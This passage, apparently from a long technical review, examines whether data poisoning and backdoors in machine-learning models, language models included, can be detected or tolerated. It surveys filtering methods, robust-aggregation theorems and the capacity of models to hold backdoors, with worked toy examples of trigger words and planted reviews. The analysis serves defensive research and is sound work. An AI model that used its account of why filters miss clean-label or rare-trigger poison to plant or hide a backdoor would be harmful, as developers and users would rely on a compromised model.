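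*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* proves a result of this kind for classifiers. The defender trains one model on trusted data and another on the suspect data, then uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for each input under each model. If the backdoor works, the suspect model's list for an input with the trigger contains only the attacker's label, and the trusted model's list omits it, so the two lists don't overlap. With two independent clean datasets and 95% confidence for each list, this would happen at most 9.75% of the time.

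This doesn't contradict Pichler and colleagues, because it assumes that the attack succeeds and that the test is run on inputs containing the trigger. It also needs a fixed set of labels, which open-ended text doesn't have, and a trusted dataset good enough to train a comparison model. A company with enough trusted text to train a competitive language model would have much less reason to use the suspect text.

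### A trigger is one more feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that the pattern in working poison is hard to spot because ordinary data is full of similar patterns. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns 1 or 0, such as one that checks whether a picture contains cat ears. A trigger rule is also a function of this kind, so every backdoor corresponds to a feature. The definition does not distinguish features that an attacker planted from those that were already there.

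This is an argument from definitions and examples, not a theorem like the one Pichler and colleagues prove. In one example, the researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat". The trained model became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible and their labels were correct, so it isn't clear why a filter should reject them.

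Adding a tennis ball to a picture is often enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody altered its training data. By most definitions, that is a backdoor. Language has many similar cases. A model trained on ordinary web pages will probably continue the words "lorem ipsum" with meaningless pseudo-Latin, because web designers use it as placeholder text. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant the same kind of behaviour, in which a rare phrase produces gibberish. The two cases differ in who put the text there and why, which a filter can't determine from the text.

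A hat on a cat is hard to detect as a trigger partly because it is natural, but natural triggers can be inconvenient for an attacker because innocent users will set them off. An attacker who wants a secret trigger has to choose something unusual, which gives the defender something to look for. Unusual features are still weak evidence of poison, because training data contains so many of them, from part numbers to surnames.

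### What existing filters assume

If no filter can work without assumptions, every filter that does work must be making some. The best-known example is the method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed for image classifiers. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every example with a given label, record the activity in one of the network's later layers, as a list of numbers called a representation.
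3. Subtract the average and find the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.
5. Repeat for the other labels, then retrain from scratch.

The method relies on poisoned examples forming a clump away from the clean ones, so the direction of greatest variation points towards the clump. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 examples of each label. As few as 250 poisoned images made the model misclassify about 90% of pictures with the trigger. The filter often removed all the poisoned images, and after retraining the misclassification rate was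 within 1% of a clean network's.

The guarantee requires the averages to be much farther apart when poison is rare. They must be about 11 standard deviations apart when poison makes up 5% of the data, 77 at 0.1%, and about 2,400 for 250 poisoned documents among the 236 million in Olmo 3's midtraining set. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work at smaller distances.

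Other requirements are also awkward for language models. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and pretraining text has no labels by which to divide it into groups. The method also relies on a network that has already learned the backdoor, which amplifies the signal. It failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw images instead. A developer would therefore have to train a model on the poisoned data before filtering it, although a small model might be enough. In their review of attacks on language models, Fendley and colleagues mention a related signal in the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

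An attacker can also break the main assumption, that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues point to attacks designed to leave no such separation, and identify comparable weaknesses in other defences. Some filters assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, but a pasted hat fits neither description. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, but clean-label poison can help. Certified defences generally rely on clean features being common enough to survive the loss of some examples. Many useful features are rare, so these defences can tolerate only a little poison before accuracy suffers.

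### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's performance on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to the training set. They tie the assumption to the attack's success, since a working backdoor must be strong at some point for the model to go from not responding to the trigger to responding to it. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

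To find the strongest feature, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to estimate how much each training image affects a model's output on every other image. Poisoned images all train the model to make the same association, so they should support one another strongly. The filter therefore looks for the group of images with the greatest mutual support. If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate, the group of the right size with the greatest mutual support is provably the set of poisoned images.

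Finding that group exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The researchers ran a quick approximate search many times and removed the images that came up most often, usually 10% of the dataset. In one test, a backdoor had cut accuracy on images with the trigger to 19.9%. The filter raised that to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. The spectral method reached only 31% on the triggered images. The new filter brought accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight versions of the attack tested. An older filter, based on whether examples help the model classify one another, did about as well on most of them.

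The assumption failed at first in one of the eight tests, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the dataset still contained enough poison to bring the backdoor to full effect, so adding another poisoned image made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the dataset fixed the problem. Other attackers could try to cause the same failure by planting more poison than they need, and the defender wouldn't know in advance which subset size to use.

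The cost is prohibitive for large language models. At the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for training their 32-billion-parameter model, 100,000 runs on half the data would cost well over $100 billion. Small stand-in models would be cheaper, but the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature also looks doubtful for text. Copyright notices, famous quotations and software licences all have openings that almost completely determine what comes next, and some of these are probably as strong as any trigger. A filter that removed the strongest features would discard a lot of harmless boilerplate and might never reach the poison.

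### Which assumptions suit language?

The theorems rule out filters built without any assumptions about clean data, but real developers always know something about it. People have studied language for a long time, and existing models can estimate how probable a piece of text is. The practical question is which known properties of clean text an attacker would find hard to imitate.

The safest assumption is that honest text is mostly fluent. One kind of filter relies on this assumption and removes words that sharply raise a text's perplexity. That should work against gibberish or a nonsense trigger inserted into a sentence, but it does little against well-written poison. Fendley and colleagues note that poisoned text has to preserve grammar, fluency and meaning to escape detection. Graf and colleagues chose natural formats for their planted comments partly because these are harder for filters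 to catch. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters tested found none of 100 poisoned examples that resembled ordinary training pairs.

A developer may also have a collection of text known to be clean, such as licensed books or web pages archived before anyone had reason to poison them. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of Hindi text models, stresses that such defences also depend on the clean data being representative. This is difficult because language changes. A filter trained on old text will flag new slang, new products and last week's news as suspicious, and those are among the main reasons to collect new text. The assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning on a narrow task such as answering customer questions, where next month's questions will probably resemble last month's.

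A limit on the amount of poison is also plausible for some datasets. If each of 1,000 contributors supplies 100 examples and at most ten contributors are dishonest, there are at most 1,000 poisoned examples. Nobody can guarantee a similar limit for the open web. With a reliable limit, the developer knows how much poison the training method has to withstand, but still doesn't know which examples to remove.

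The most useful assumption may be about the attacker's aims. There are endless possible triggers, but fewer behaviours that a developer urgently needs to prevent. Whatever the trigger is, a filter can look for documents that teach a model to run destructive commands or reveal private instructions. Pichler and colleagues say a detector needs this sort of knowledge about the adversary. The filter works best when honest documents rarely contain the behaviour. It works less well when they often do, as with security manuals that print dangerous commands to warn against them. It offers almost no help against the publicist, whose planted documents only praise a film studio.

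## How much accuracy must any training method lose to malicious contributors?

A developer who can't find the poison can still try to train in a way that tolerates it, as the film magazine did when it took the median star rating. Several theorems limit how well any possible training method can do this. But they measure damage in different ways, and some of that damage would make no difference to anyone using a language model.

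### The error no learner can avoid

Kearns and Li proved the classic limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their learner must work out an unknown yes-or-no rule, such as which reviews are favourable, from examples of each kind. Each time the learner asks for an example, an attacker supplies it with probability β. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. No learner can guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β) against this attacker, which is 1.01% when β is 1%.

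The proof uses two situations that produce the same data but need different answers. Suppose the magazine knows that one of two rules is true. Under the first, reviews that mention a lighthouse are favourable and those that mention a windmill are unfavourable. Under the second, the reverse is true. The rules agree about all other reviews.

Suppose the first rule is true, and 1.01% of honest favourable reviews mention a lighthouse while 1.01% of honest unfavourable ones mention a windmill. The prankster supplies 1% of each pile, adding windmill reviews to the favourable pile and lighthouse reviews to the unfavourable one. Each pile is then 1% lighthouse reviews, 1% windmill reviews and 98% others. If the second rule were true and the prankster did the reverse, the same two piles would result.

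The magazine can only guess which rule is right, and if it guesses wrong, it misjudges 1.01% of the honest reviews of each kind. Calling both topics favourable doesn't help, because each rule makes one of them unfavourable, and Kearns and Li require a low error rate on each kind separately.

The theorem applies to almost any useful set of rules. The set only has to contain two rules that disagree in both directions, as these do, and agree on at least one favourable and one unfavourable example. But honest examples that distinguish the two rules must be rare. If 5% of honest favourable reviews mentioned lighthouses, they would far outnumber the planted windmill reviews, and the magazine could tell which rule was true.

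More data doesn't remove the limit on the malicious rate a learner can tolerate. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* reports that learning takes many examples even when the rate is slightly below that limit. The number needed roughly quadruples each time the gap between the actual rate and the limit halves.

The limit is still fairly mild. Kearns and Li show that a learner can keep its error below about four times the malicious rate β by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, although finding that rule may take impractically long. At a malicious rate of 1%, the unavoidable error in the worst case is therefore between about 1% and 4%. Learners that see only positive examples can do much worse. When the rule requires certain features, out of *n*, to be present or absent, their unavoidable error is about (*n* − 1)β,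 which is 20% for 21 features at the same malicious rate.

In this model, chance decides which examples the attacker controls. Under "nasty noise", a stronger attacker chooses which honest examples to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two attackers when the learner has limited computing time. They report that the results differ greatly depending on whether the learner must cope with any distribution of data or only one fixed distribution.

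These results reveal little about backdoors, because the error rate is an average over honest data. If no honest text contains the trigger, a backdoored model can have the same error rate as a clean one. The backdoor worked in Souly and colleagues' largest models even though poison made up only 0.00016% of the training text, and a loss of that size in average accuracy would be negligible.

### Averaging the honest contributors

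A more ambitious argument comes from El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They claim that securing large models will require a significant loss of accuracy. (They make a parallel case about differential privacy, which limits how much any one contributor's data can affect the model.)

The argument starts from how training works. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way and how strongly to adjust each weight so that the model fits the data better. If the data come from *N* contributors, the overall gradient is the average of *N* gradients, one computed from each contributor's data. The software uses this average to adjust the weights slightly, then repeats the process many times. If some contributors are malicious, the developer would like to average only the honest gradients, but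 doesn't know which those are.

Suppose *m* of the *N* contributors are malicious, and each submits a list of numbers, or vector, of length at most Δ. The theorem states that no method can guarantee an estimate of the honest average with a squared error of at most

*m*²Δ² / (2(*N* − *m*)²)

An example with single numbers shows why. Ten contributors, one of them malicious, each submit a number between −9 and 9. Nine submit −9 and one submits +9. If the contributor who submitted +9 is malicious, the honest average is −9. If one of those who submitted −9 is malicious, the honest numbers are eight −9s and the +9, which average −7. The developer sees the same ten numbers in both cases. An estimate of −8 is off by 1 in each case, and any other estimate is off by more than 1 in one of them.

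In general, *N* − *m* contributors submit −Δ and *m* submit +Δ. The two possible honest averages differ by 2*m*Δ/(*N* − *m*), so any estimate is at least *m*Δ/(*N* − *m*) away from one of them. This bound is slightly stronger than the theorem as stated, and according to a footnote in the paper, the bound on the squared error can be almost doubled.

The unavoidable error, as a fraction of Δ, is *m*/(*N* − *m*). If β is the malicious share *m*/*N*, this equals β/(1 − β), the same expression that Kearns and Li found.

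### Is a squared error of a million large?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² weights, the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10⁶. This assumes that Δ is about the square root of the number of weights, or a million, as it would be if a typical entry in each gradient had a size of about 1. The formula in the theorem gives a limit of about 501,000, but the stronger version in the footnote gives just over a million, which supports the paper's figure.

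A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000 between vectors up to a million long. Spread over 10¹² weights, it is a typical error of 0.001 in numbers of size 1. The total is large because it sums the errors of so many weights. It also depends on the units. If the developer divided every gradient by a million and took steps a million times larger, training would be the same, but the squared error would fall from a million to one millionth.

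Small errors can still matter late in training. By then the model is close to the best compromise between the honest contributors, so their gradients average to nearly zero, even though each one may still be large. An error of 0.1% of Δ can then be larger than the average the developer is trying to estimate, which gives the attacker some control over where training ends up.

The number of weights also matters less than the example suggests. The proof puts all the disagreement between contributors along a single direction. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) uses a guarantee that depends on the largest variance of the honest gradients in any one direction. With the best averaging methods, the squared error is at most roughly that variance times the malicious share.

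Suppose a billion contributors have gradients that differ independently in each of the 10¹² weights, with a variance of 1. Chance alone would raise the largest sample variance in any direction to about 1,000. If one in a thousand contributors were malicious, the squared error would be around 1, up to a constant factor. This guarantee is about a million times better than the one in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example, although the vectors are equally long.

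One method with this guarantee considers every possible group of *N* − *m* gradients, picks the group whose largest variance is smallest, and averages it. With a billion contributors, there are far too many groups to check. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) offers a faster method, whose running time is nearly proportional to the amount of data. It blocked many existing poisoning attacks in experiments and cost little accuracy when there was no attack. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.)

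### Three premises about the data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely on three premises to apply the theorem to language models. The first is that the models need text from unverified users. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 100 times as many words as all those books. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's earlier language model PaLM. Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone, so it may be optimistic to assume that only one user in a thousand is malicious.

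This premise is sound, but it makes contributors hard to count. The theorem assumes a known number of contributors, most of them honest. On the open web, one person can run thousands of accounts, and no method can guarantee anything useful once half of the contributors are malicious.

The second premise is that models are most accurate when they memorise their training data, which takes an enormous number of weights. This premise is doubtful for current pretraining. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and learned from trillions of tokens, so it cannot have memorised most of them.

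Complete memorisation could help the defender. When a model has enough weights to fit every honest contributor's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training approaches that fit, so a malicious gradient large enough to do damage stands out. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that training such a model can reach the optimum for the honest data despite the attackers, if there are few enough of them and the honest gradients become similar quickly enough.

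Language probably doesn't allow such a perfect fit because honest contributors' data differ from one another, which is the third premise, heterogeneity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of people completing the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some will write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. No set of weights can predict all of these with certainty, so the honest contributors' gradients can't all be zero at once.

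### When honest contributors agree

The problem largely disappears without heterogeneity. If the developer knows that all nine honest contributors will submit the same number, the median is that number whatever the tenth submits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that training can withstand poison if most contributors are honest and each provides enough data drawn from the same distribution. Each must provide enough data because even people with identical habits would submit different small samples.

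Robust averaging can reduce accuracy when contributors differ. If 11 people submit +1 and 10 submit −1, the average is close to zero, but the median is +1, which represents only 11 of the 21. Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect without any attackers, using handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When every contributor had a similar mix of digits, taking the median for each weight gave 97.7% accuracy. When contributors had different digits, accuracy fell to 80.4%, while plain averaging still achieved 98.8%.

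Attackers can exploit this by copying an honest contributor. The copies match genuine submissions, so a filter has no grounds for rejecting them, but they give that contributor's data extra influence. In a test with five attackers among 25 contributors, accuracy was 64.3% with the median and 92.7% with plain averaging. A fix called bucketing averages contributions in small random groups, then applies the robust method to the group averages. With groups of two, it raised the median's accuracy to 78.6%. A different method, which limits how far each contribution can pull the average, reached 91.5% without bucketing.

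For a language model, the equivalent of a rare digit might be text in a minority language or text that expresses an unpopular opinion. A training method that gives less weight to unusual contributions would resist some poison, but it would also learn less from the people who wrote such text.

### From averages to language models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that finding an average is itself a learning problem. If the model is a single vector and its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is the total squared distance to the contributors' vectors, the best model is their average. A training method that secured *every* learning problem would therefore have to estimate averages more accurately than the theorem allows.

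A developer doesn't need a method that works for every problem. Language modelling might be much easier to secure than the hardest case, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it is. The bound also assumes worst-case data, in which the honest contributors may be split between two opposite extremes.

The theorem measures distance between vectors, which isn't the same as harm. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. A small change to the weights might be enough to plant a backdoor.

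Other theorems avoid this problem by measuring the loss directly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that malicious contributors can force an extra loss of order

βζ²/μ

where ζ² is the heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average, and μ describes how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Doubling either the malicious share or the heterogeneity doubles the unavoidable loss. The proof uses bowl-shaped loss functions with a single lowest point, which the loss of a language model is not.

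*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) allows more complicated loss functions. It gives a limit on how small the average honest gradient can become, and this limit also grows with heterogeneity. However, a small gradient shows only that training has nearly stopped changing the model, which can happen at a bad model as well as a good one. The setting also has no trusted central computer, so participants have to agree on a model by exchanging messages. A company that collects all of its data in one place doesn't face that problem.

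### Sending text instead of gradients

Most of these theorems assume that a malicious contributor can send any gradient. Someone who poisons web pages can only publish text, from which the developer's software computes the gradient. This makes the attacker weaker, unless some text would have the same effect as the gradient they would have sent.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, a poisoned dataset can bring a shared model arbitrarily close to any target that malicious gradients could reach, provided those gradients converge over time. In their setting, each user has a personal model, and all the personal models influence the shared one. The system must guarantee that any user who provides enough honest data will get the personal model they want. An attacker can exploit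 this guarantee by supplying data that fit a chosen model. The system learns that model as the attacker's own, which pulls the shared model towards the attacker's target. The proof requires convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped or flat and have no separate valleys, so it covers linear and logistic regression but not language models.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) later showed, without using the equivalence, that poisoned data alone can force a loss of the same order, βζ²/μ. Their paper, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, also proves that a known defence keeps the loss to this order, even when attackers send arbitrary gradients. For each weight, the defence drops the highest and lowest gradient values and averages the rest. The guarantee covers some non-convex loss functions, but the proof that no method can do better uses a simple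 quadratic one.

The same paper also considers poison scattered through everyone's data instead of concentrated in a few malicious contributors. The unavoidable loss then depends on how much the examples within each contributor's data vary, not on how much contributors differ. When contributors are very different, a few wholly malicious ones can do more damage than the same amount of poison spread evenly. A developer can use this distinction only if they know who contributed which data.

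Poisoned data and arbitrary gradients also differ in how they affect a model's performance on unseen data. Boudou and colleagues study instability, which is how much a trained model's loss on any example can change when a single honest training example changes. When instability is lower, performance on the training data better predicts performance on unseen data. For convex losses, poisoned data add instability proportional to *m*/(*N* − *m*), while arbitrary gradients can add a larger amount, proportional to the square root of *m*/(*N* − 2*m*).

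The difference arises because an attacker who sends gradients can watch training and react, while a poisoner has to commit to a dataset in advance. In the proof of the larger effect, the attackers change their behaviour drastically when they notice that one honest example has changed. This proof requires at least a third of the contributors to be malicious, so it doesn't establish a difference when attackers are rare. Even so, results about malicious gradients may overstate what an attacker can do by publishing text.

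### An attacker who knows the question

The limits so far concern average performance, but an attacker may care about only one answer. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows which test input the model will face and can replace a share β of the training examples. The learner doesn't know the input. When some rule in a given set fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to β times the set's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the rules are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination.

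For example, suppose that 50 rare topics each appear in 0.1% of a magazine's reviews, and that knowing the right label for one topic doesn't help predict the others. An attacker who can replace 0.1% of the reviews can remove every honest review on the topic of the next test. The model then has to guess, and will be wrong half the time. The test falls on one of the rare topics 5% of the time, so the error rate is 2.5%. An attacker who didn't know the topic could remove the reviews on only one of the 50, for an error rate of 0.05%. An attacker who can only add reviews could have a similar effect by adding as many mislabelled reviews on the topic as there are honest ones.

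Hanneke and colleagues also give a method whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It splits the data into about seven times as many parts as the maximum number of poisoned examples, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so poisoning can corrupt at most about a seventh of the votes. With a million examples and a poisoned share of 0.1%, the method trains 7,000 models on about 143 examples each. At the same poisoned share, adding data would increase the number of models but not the number of examples each one gets.

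Neural networks are so flexible that the formula guarantees almost nothing about them. If the VC dimension is in the billions, even one poisoned example in a million makes the guaranteed error larger than 100%. But this is again a worst case over all possible data. Unlike in the example of the 50 topics, what a model learns about one topic in real language usually helps with others.

The result also assumes that a perfect rule exists, which is rarely true of text. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) explains the harder case with a coin-toss example. The learner sees a record of past tosses and has to predict the next one. The attacker knows how the next toss will land and can alter a share β of the record.

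Suppose the coin is fair, the record has 10,000 tosses, and the learner always predicts the more common side. The number of heads is typically within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can nearly always make the majority differ from the toss being predicted. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness.

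A learner that makes random choices can do better by predicting heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads in the record. The rise can't be too gradual, or the learner will often predict the less likely side of a clearly biased coin. If the probability climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the share of heads goes from 40% to 60%, then somewhere in that range raising the share by one percentage point must raise the probability by about five percentage points.

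Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable extra error is about the square root of the product of β, the poisoned share, and the VC dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a single coin and a poisoned share of 1%, this is on the order of 10%. More data doesn't reduce this error. The guarantee can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance.

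Questions on which honest writers disagree are like the coin. In the film studio example, honest opinion was evenly split and the publicist planted 1% of the documents. A model that always gave the majority view would praise the studio every time. A model that praised it as often as the training text did would do so 50.5% of the time, up from 50% without the planted documents.

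## Does every model have room for a backdoor?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without hurting average accuracy only if the model is flexible enough to give wrong answers to triggered inputs while still answering ordinary inputs correctly. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out exactly when a classifier has that flexibility.

### Fitting two rules at once

In their setting, a learner sorts inputs into two classes, and at least one rule in a known set labels all honest inputs correctly. The attacker knows that rule and the distribution of honest data, and chooses a target label and a trigger, a change to the input that leaves its correct label the same. The attacker adds the trigger to honest examples from the other class, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set. The learner picks any rule that fits the whole training set perfectly.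 The attack succeeds if such a rule exists and if, with high probability, the chosen rule gives the target label to nearly all triggered inputs from the other class. This has to hold however much clean data the learner has.

Suppose the film magazine's review sorter counts three words: "superb", "dull" and "florbit", a nonsense word that no honest reviewer uses. A review is favourable if it has more "superb"s than "dull"s, and the two counts always differ by between one and five. The prankster takes scathing reviews, adds one "florbit" to each and marks them favourable. The following score fits every review in the file, with positive scores counted as favourable:

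score = (number of "superb"s) − (number of "dull"s) + 10 × (number of "florbit"s)

A review with five "dull"s and no "superb"s scores −5, but adding one "florbit" raises the score to +5. Scores for honest reviews don't change because those reviews contain no "florbit"s.

The honest reviews don't constrain the third weight, so the planted reviews alone determine it. Manoj and Blum prove that the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension of the rules and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. But the formula doesn't explain their figure of 250 poisoned examples, since a neural network's VC dimension can be in the billions.

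### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum call the room for such additions memorisation capacity. It is the largest number *k* of separate groups of inputs that can be labelled freely. Each group gets one of two labels, and for every one of the 2ᵏ ways to assign them, some rule must give those labels and still agree with the correct rule on honest data with probability 1. For backdoors, the count includes only groups that an allowed trigger can produce.

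A backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one, but not if it is zero. The review sorter shows why a capacity of at least one is sufficient. It is also necessary, because a successful attack must leave ordinary accuracy intact. If triggered inputs made up some share of honest data, mislabelling them would reduce that accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore have probability zero in honest data, and a rule that mislabels them has memorised an extra group. In this framework a trigger is a feature that is unused in honest data, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues describe it as just one more feature.

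For linear rules like the magazine's, the capacity is at least the number of features minus the number of dimensions that honest data occupy. If a sorter counts 10,000 words and honest reviewers use only 9,000 of them, it has room for at least 1,000 backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

The attacker may not need to know which features are unused. If honest data occupy 100 dimensions out of a million, a trigger that shifts the input in a random direction has about 1% of its length within those 100. Such a trigger works if that part is too small to move honest inputs across the true boundary between the classes. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj's doctoral thesis, shows that the total number of dimensions has to be of order (*s* + log(1/δ))/γ², where *s* is the number of dimensions the honest data occupy, γ is the gap between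 honest inputs and the boundary, and δ is the attacker's chance of failure.

### A problem with no room

Now suppose the magazine gives each review only two scores from −1 to 1, one for what it says about the acting and one for what it says about the plot. A review is favourable if the two scores add up to more than zero. Honest reviews cover every part of the square of possible scores, and the sorter can only divide that square with a straight line through its centre.

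No backdoor is possible here. To fit mislabelled reviews, the sorter would have to tilt the line, and any tilt also mislabels honest reviews in the wedge between the old line and the new one. For example, counting the plot score double would mislabel 12.5% of honest reviews if they were spread evenly over the square. A smaller tilt would mislabel fewer honest reviews, but always some. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear rules in any number of dimensions when honest data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) and the attacker can't submit anything outside it.

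Filling the space with honest data doesn't rule out a backdoor if the rules are more flexible. Suppose each review has a single score between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches once, at 0.5. A sorter that allows up to five switches has four left over. It can use them to mislabel two isolated points, because each point takes one switch to the wrong label and one back. Honest reviews almost never land on exactly those points, so accuracy doesn't drop.

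A developer can sometimes remove the room for a backdoor by restricting the rules a model can learn. Suppose the three-word sorter must give every training review a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and no weight can exceed 2 in size. The honest reviews then force "superb" and "dull" to have weights of at least 1 in size, so one "florbit" would need a weight of at least 6 to give a review with five "dull"s a high enough positive score. No permitted rule fits the file, so the magazine can tell that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum prove a general version for linear classifiers, but their proof assumes that the honest data leave a clear gap around the boundary and that the trigger is no larger than that gap.

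### Nearly unused directions

Real data rarely divide so neatly into used and unused features. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) model the trigger as shifting the input by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs stay within a constant factor of a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

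If honest data never vary in some direction, any shift in that direction works as a trigger, however small. If the data follow bell curves that vary in every direction, the best trigger points where they vary least, and its length must grow like √(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of training examples. It must grow because a clean model improves with more data, so the attacker has to meet a stricter standard. But going from a thousand examples to a billion raises the required length by only about 73%, so honest data that vary slightly in every direction offer only limited protection.

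These results assume that poison makes up a fixed share of the data. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as that share shrinks towards zero, which is the case that matters most for web-scale training.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger triggers make attacks more successful, whereas Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find that strengthening the trigger can weaken the attack. The results differ because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing, while Flynn and colleagues vary its strength in training and hold it fixed in testing. In the magazine's case, if every planted review contained "florbit" 100 times, the model could fit them all by giving the word a weight of 0.1. A later review with a single "florbit" would then gain only 0.1 points and stay unfavourable. The theory covers linear-type models with about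 as many features as examples, but Flynn and colleagues also saw attack success rise and then fall with trigger strength in an image-recognition network.

### Why filtering and robust learning stand or fall together

If a model has room for a backdoor, the developer can either remove the poison or find a training method that withstands it. Manoj and Blum's proofs show why these are nearly the same problem. Here a robust model is one that labels almost all inputs correctly even after the attacker adds any allowed trigger.

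If a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and removes enough poison, the developer can train a robust model on what is left. To do this, the developer chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors when every allowed trigger is tried on every remaining example.

The other direction turns a robust training method into a filter:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust model on each half.
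3. Have each model label the half it didn't see.
4. Delete every example whose given label differs from the model's.

Suppose 1,200 of 12,000 reviews are planted, and each model classifies 99% of reviews correctly, with or without the trigger. The planted reviews are scathing but labelled favourable, so a correct classification contradicts the label. The procedure removes about 1,188 planted reviews and 108 honest ones, which leaves 12 planted reviews among 10,704.

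The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The developer knows the full set of triggers the attacker could use, though not which one they chose.
- Triggers never change the correct label, and every poisoned example carries the wrong one.
- Some rule in the set labels all honest inputs correctly, with or without a trigger.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension even when an error under any allowed trigger counts as an error, and there is enough clean data to match.
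- Poison makes up at most a third of the data when going from filter to robust model, and at most a sixth in the other direction, where the training method must tolerate twice the actual share.

Under these conditions, good filtering is necessary and sufficient for robust learning. If there is a true barrier to filtering, a developer can't get around it with a better training method, because that method could itself be used to filter the data. The theorem of Pichler and colleagues isn't such a barrier, since it concerns detecting any poison at all, even if it's harmless. The magazine's median star rating doesn't contradict the equivalence either, because a median doesn't provide predictions for individual reviews that could be compared with their labels.

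A defender who knows the possible triggers can also detect an attack. If the magazine knows that "florbit" might be a trigger, it can require a rule that gives the same answer with or without the word. Such a rule can't fit the planted reviews, so high training error reveals them. Manoj and Blum tried this with a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and the training error under worst-case triggers rose with the share of poisoned examples.

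### What carries over to language models

Several of these assumptions fail for language models. The developer can't list every possible trigger. Clean-label poison has no wrong label for the two-halves filter to detect. Text usually has many acceptable continuations, so no rule predicts it perfectly. Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension don't explain why neural networks perform well on new data. Their proofs are about sorting inputs into two classes, although Wang and colleagues extend their result about unused directions to models that generate outputs.

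Taken literally, the definition of memorisation capacity implies that a language model has no room for a backdoor, because almost any string could appear in honest text, and a backdoored model must therefore make some errors on such text. This does not protect against a trigger so rare that no training set will contain an honest use of it.

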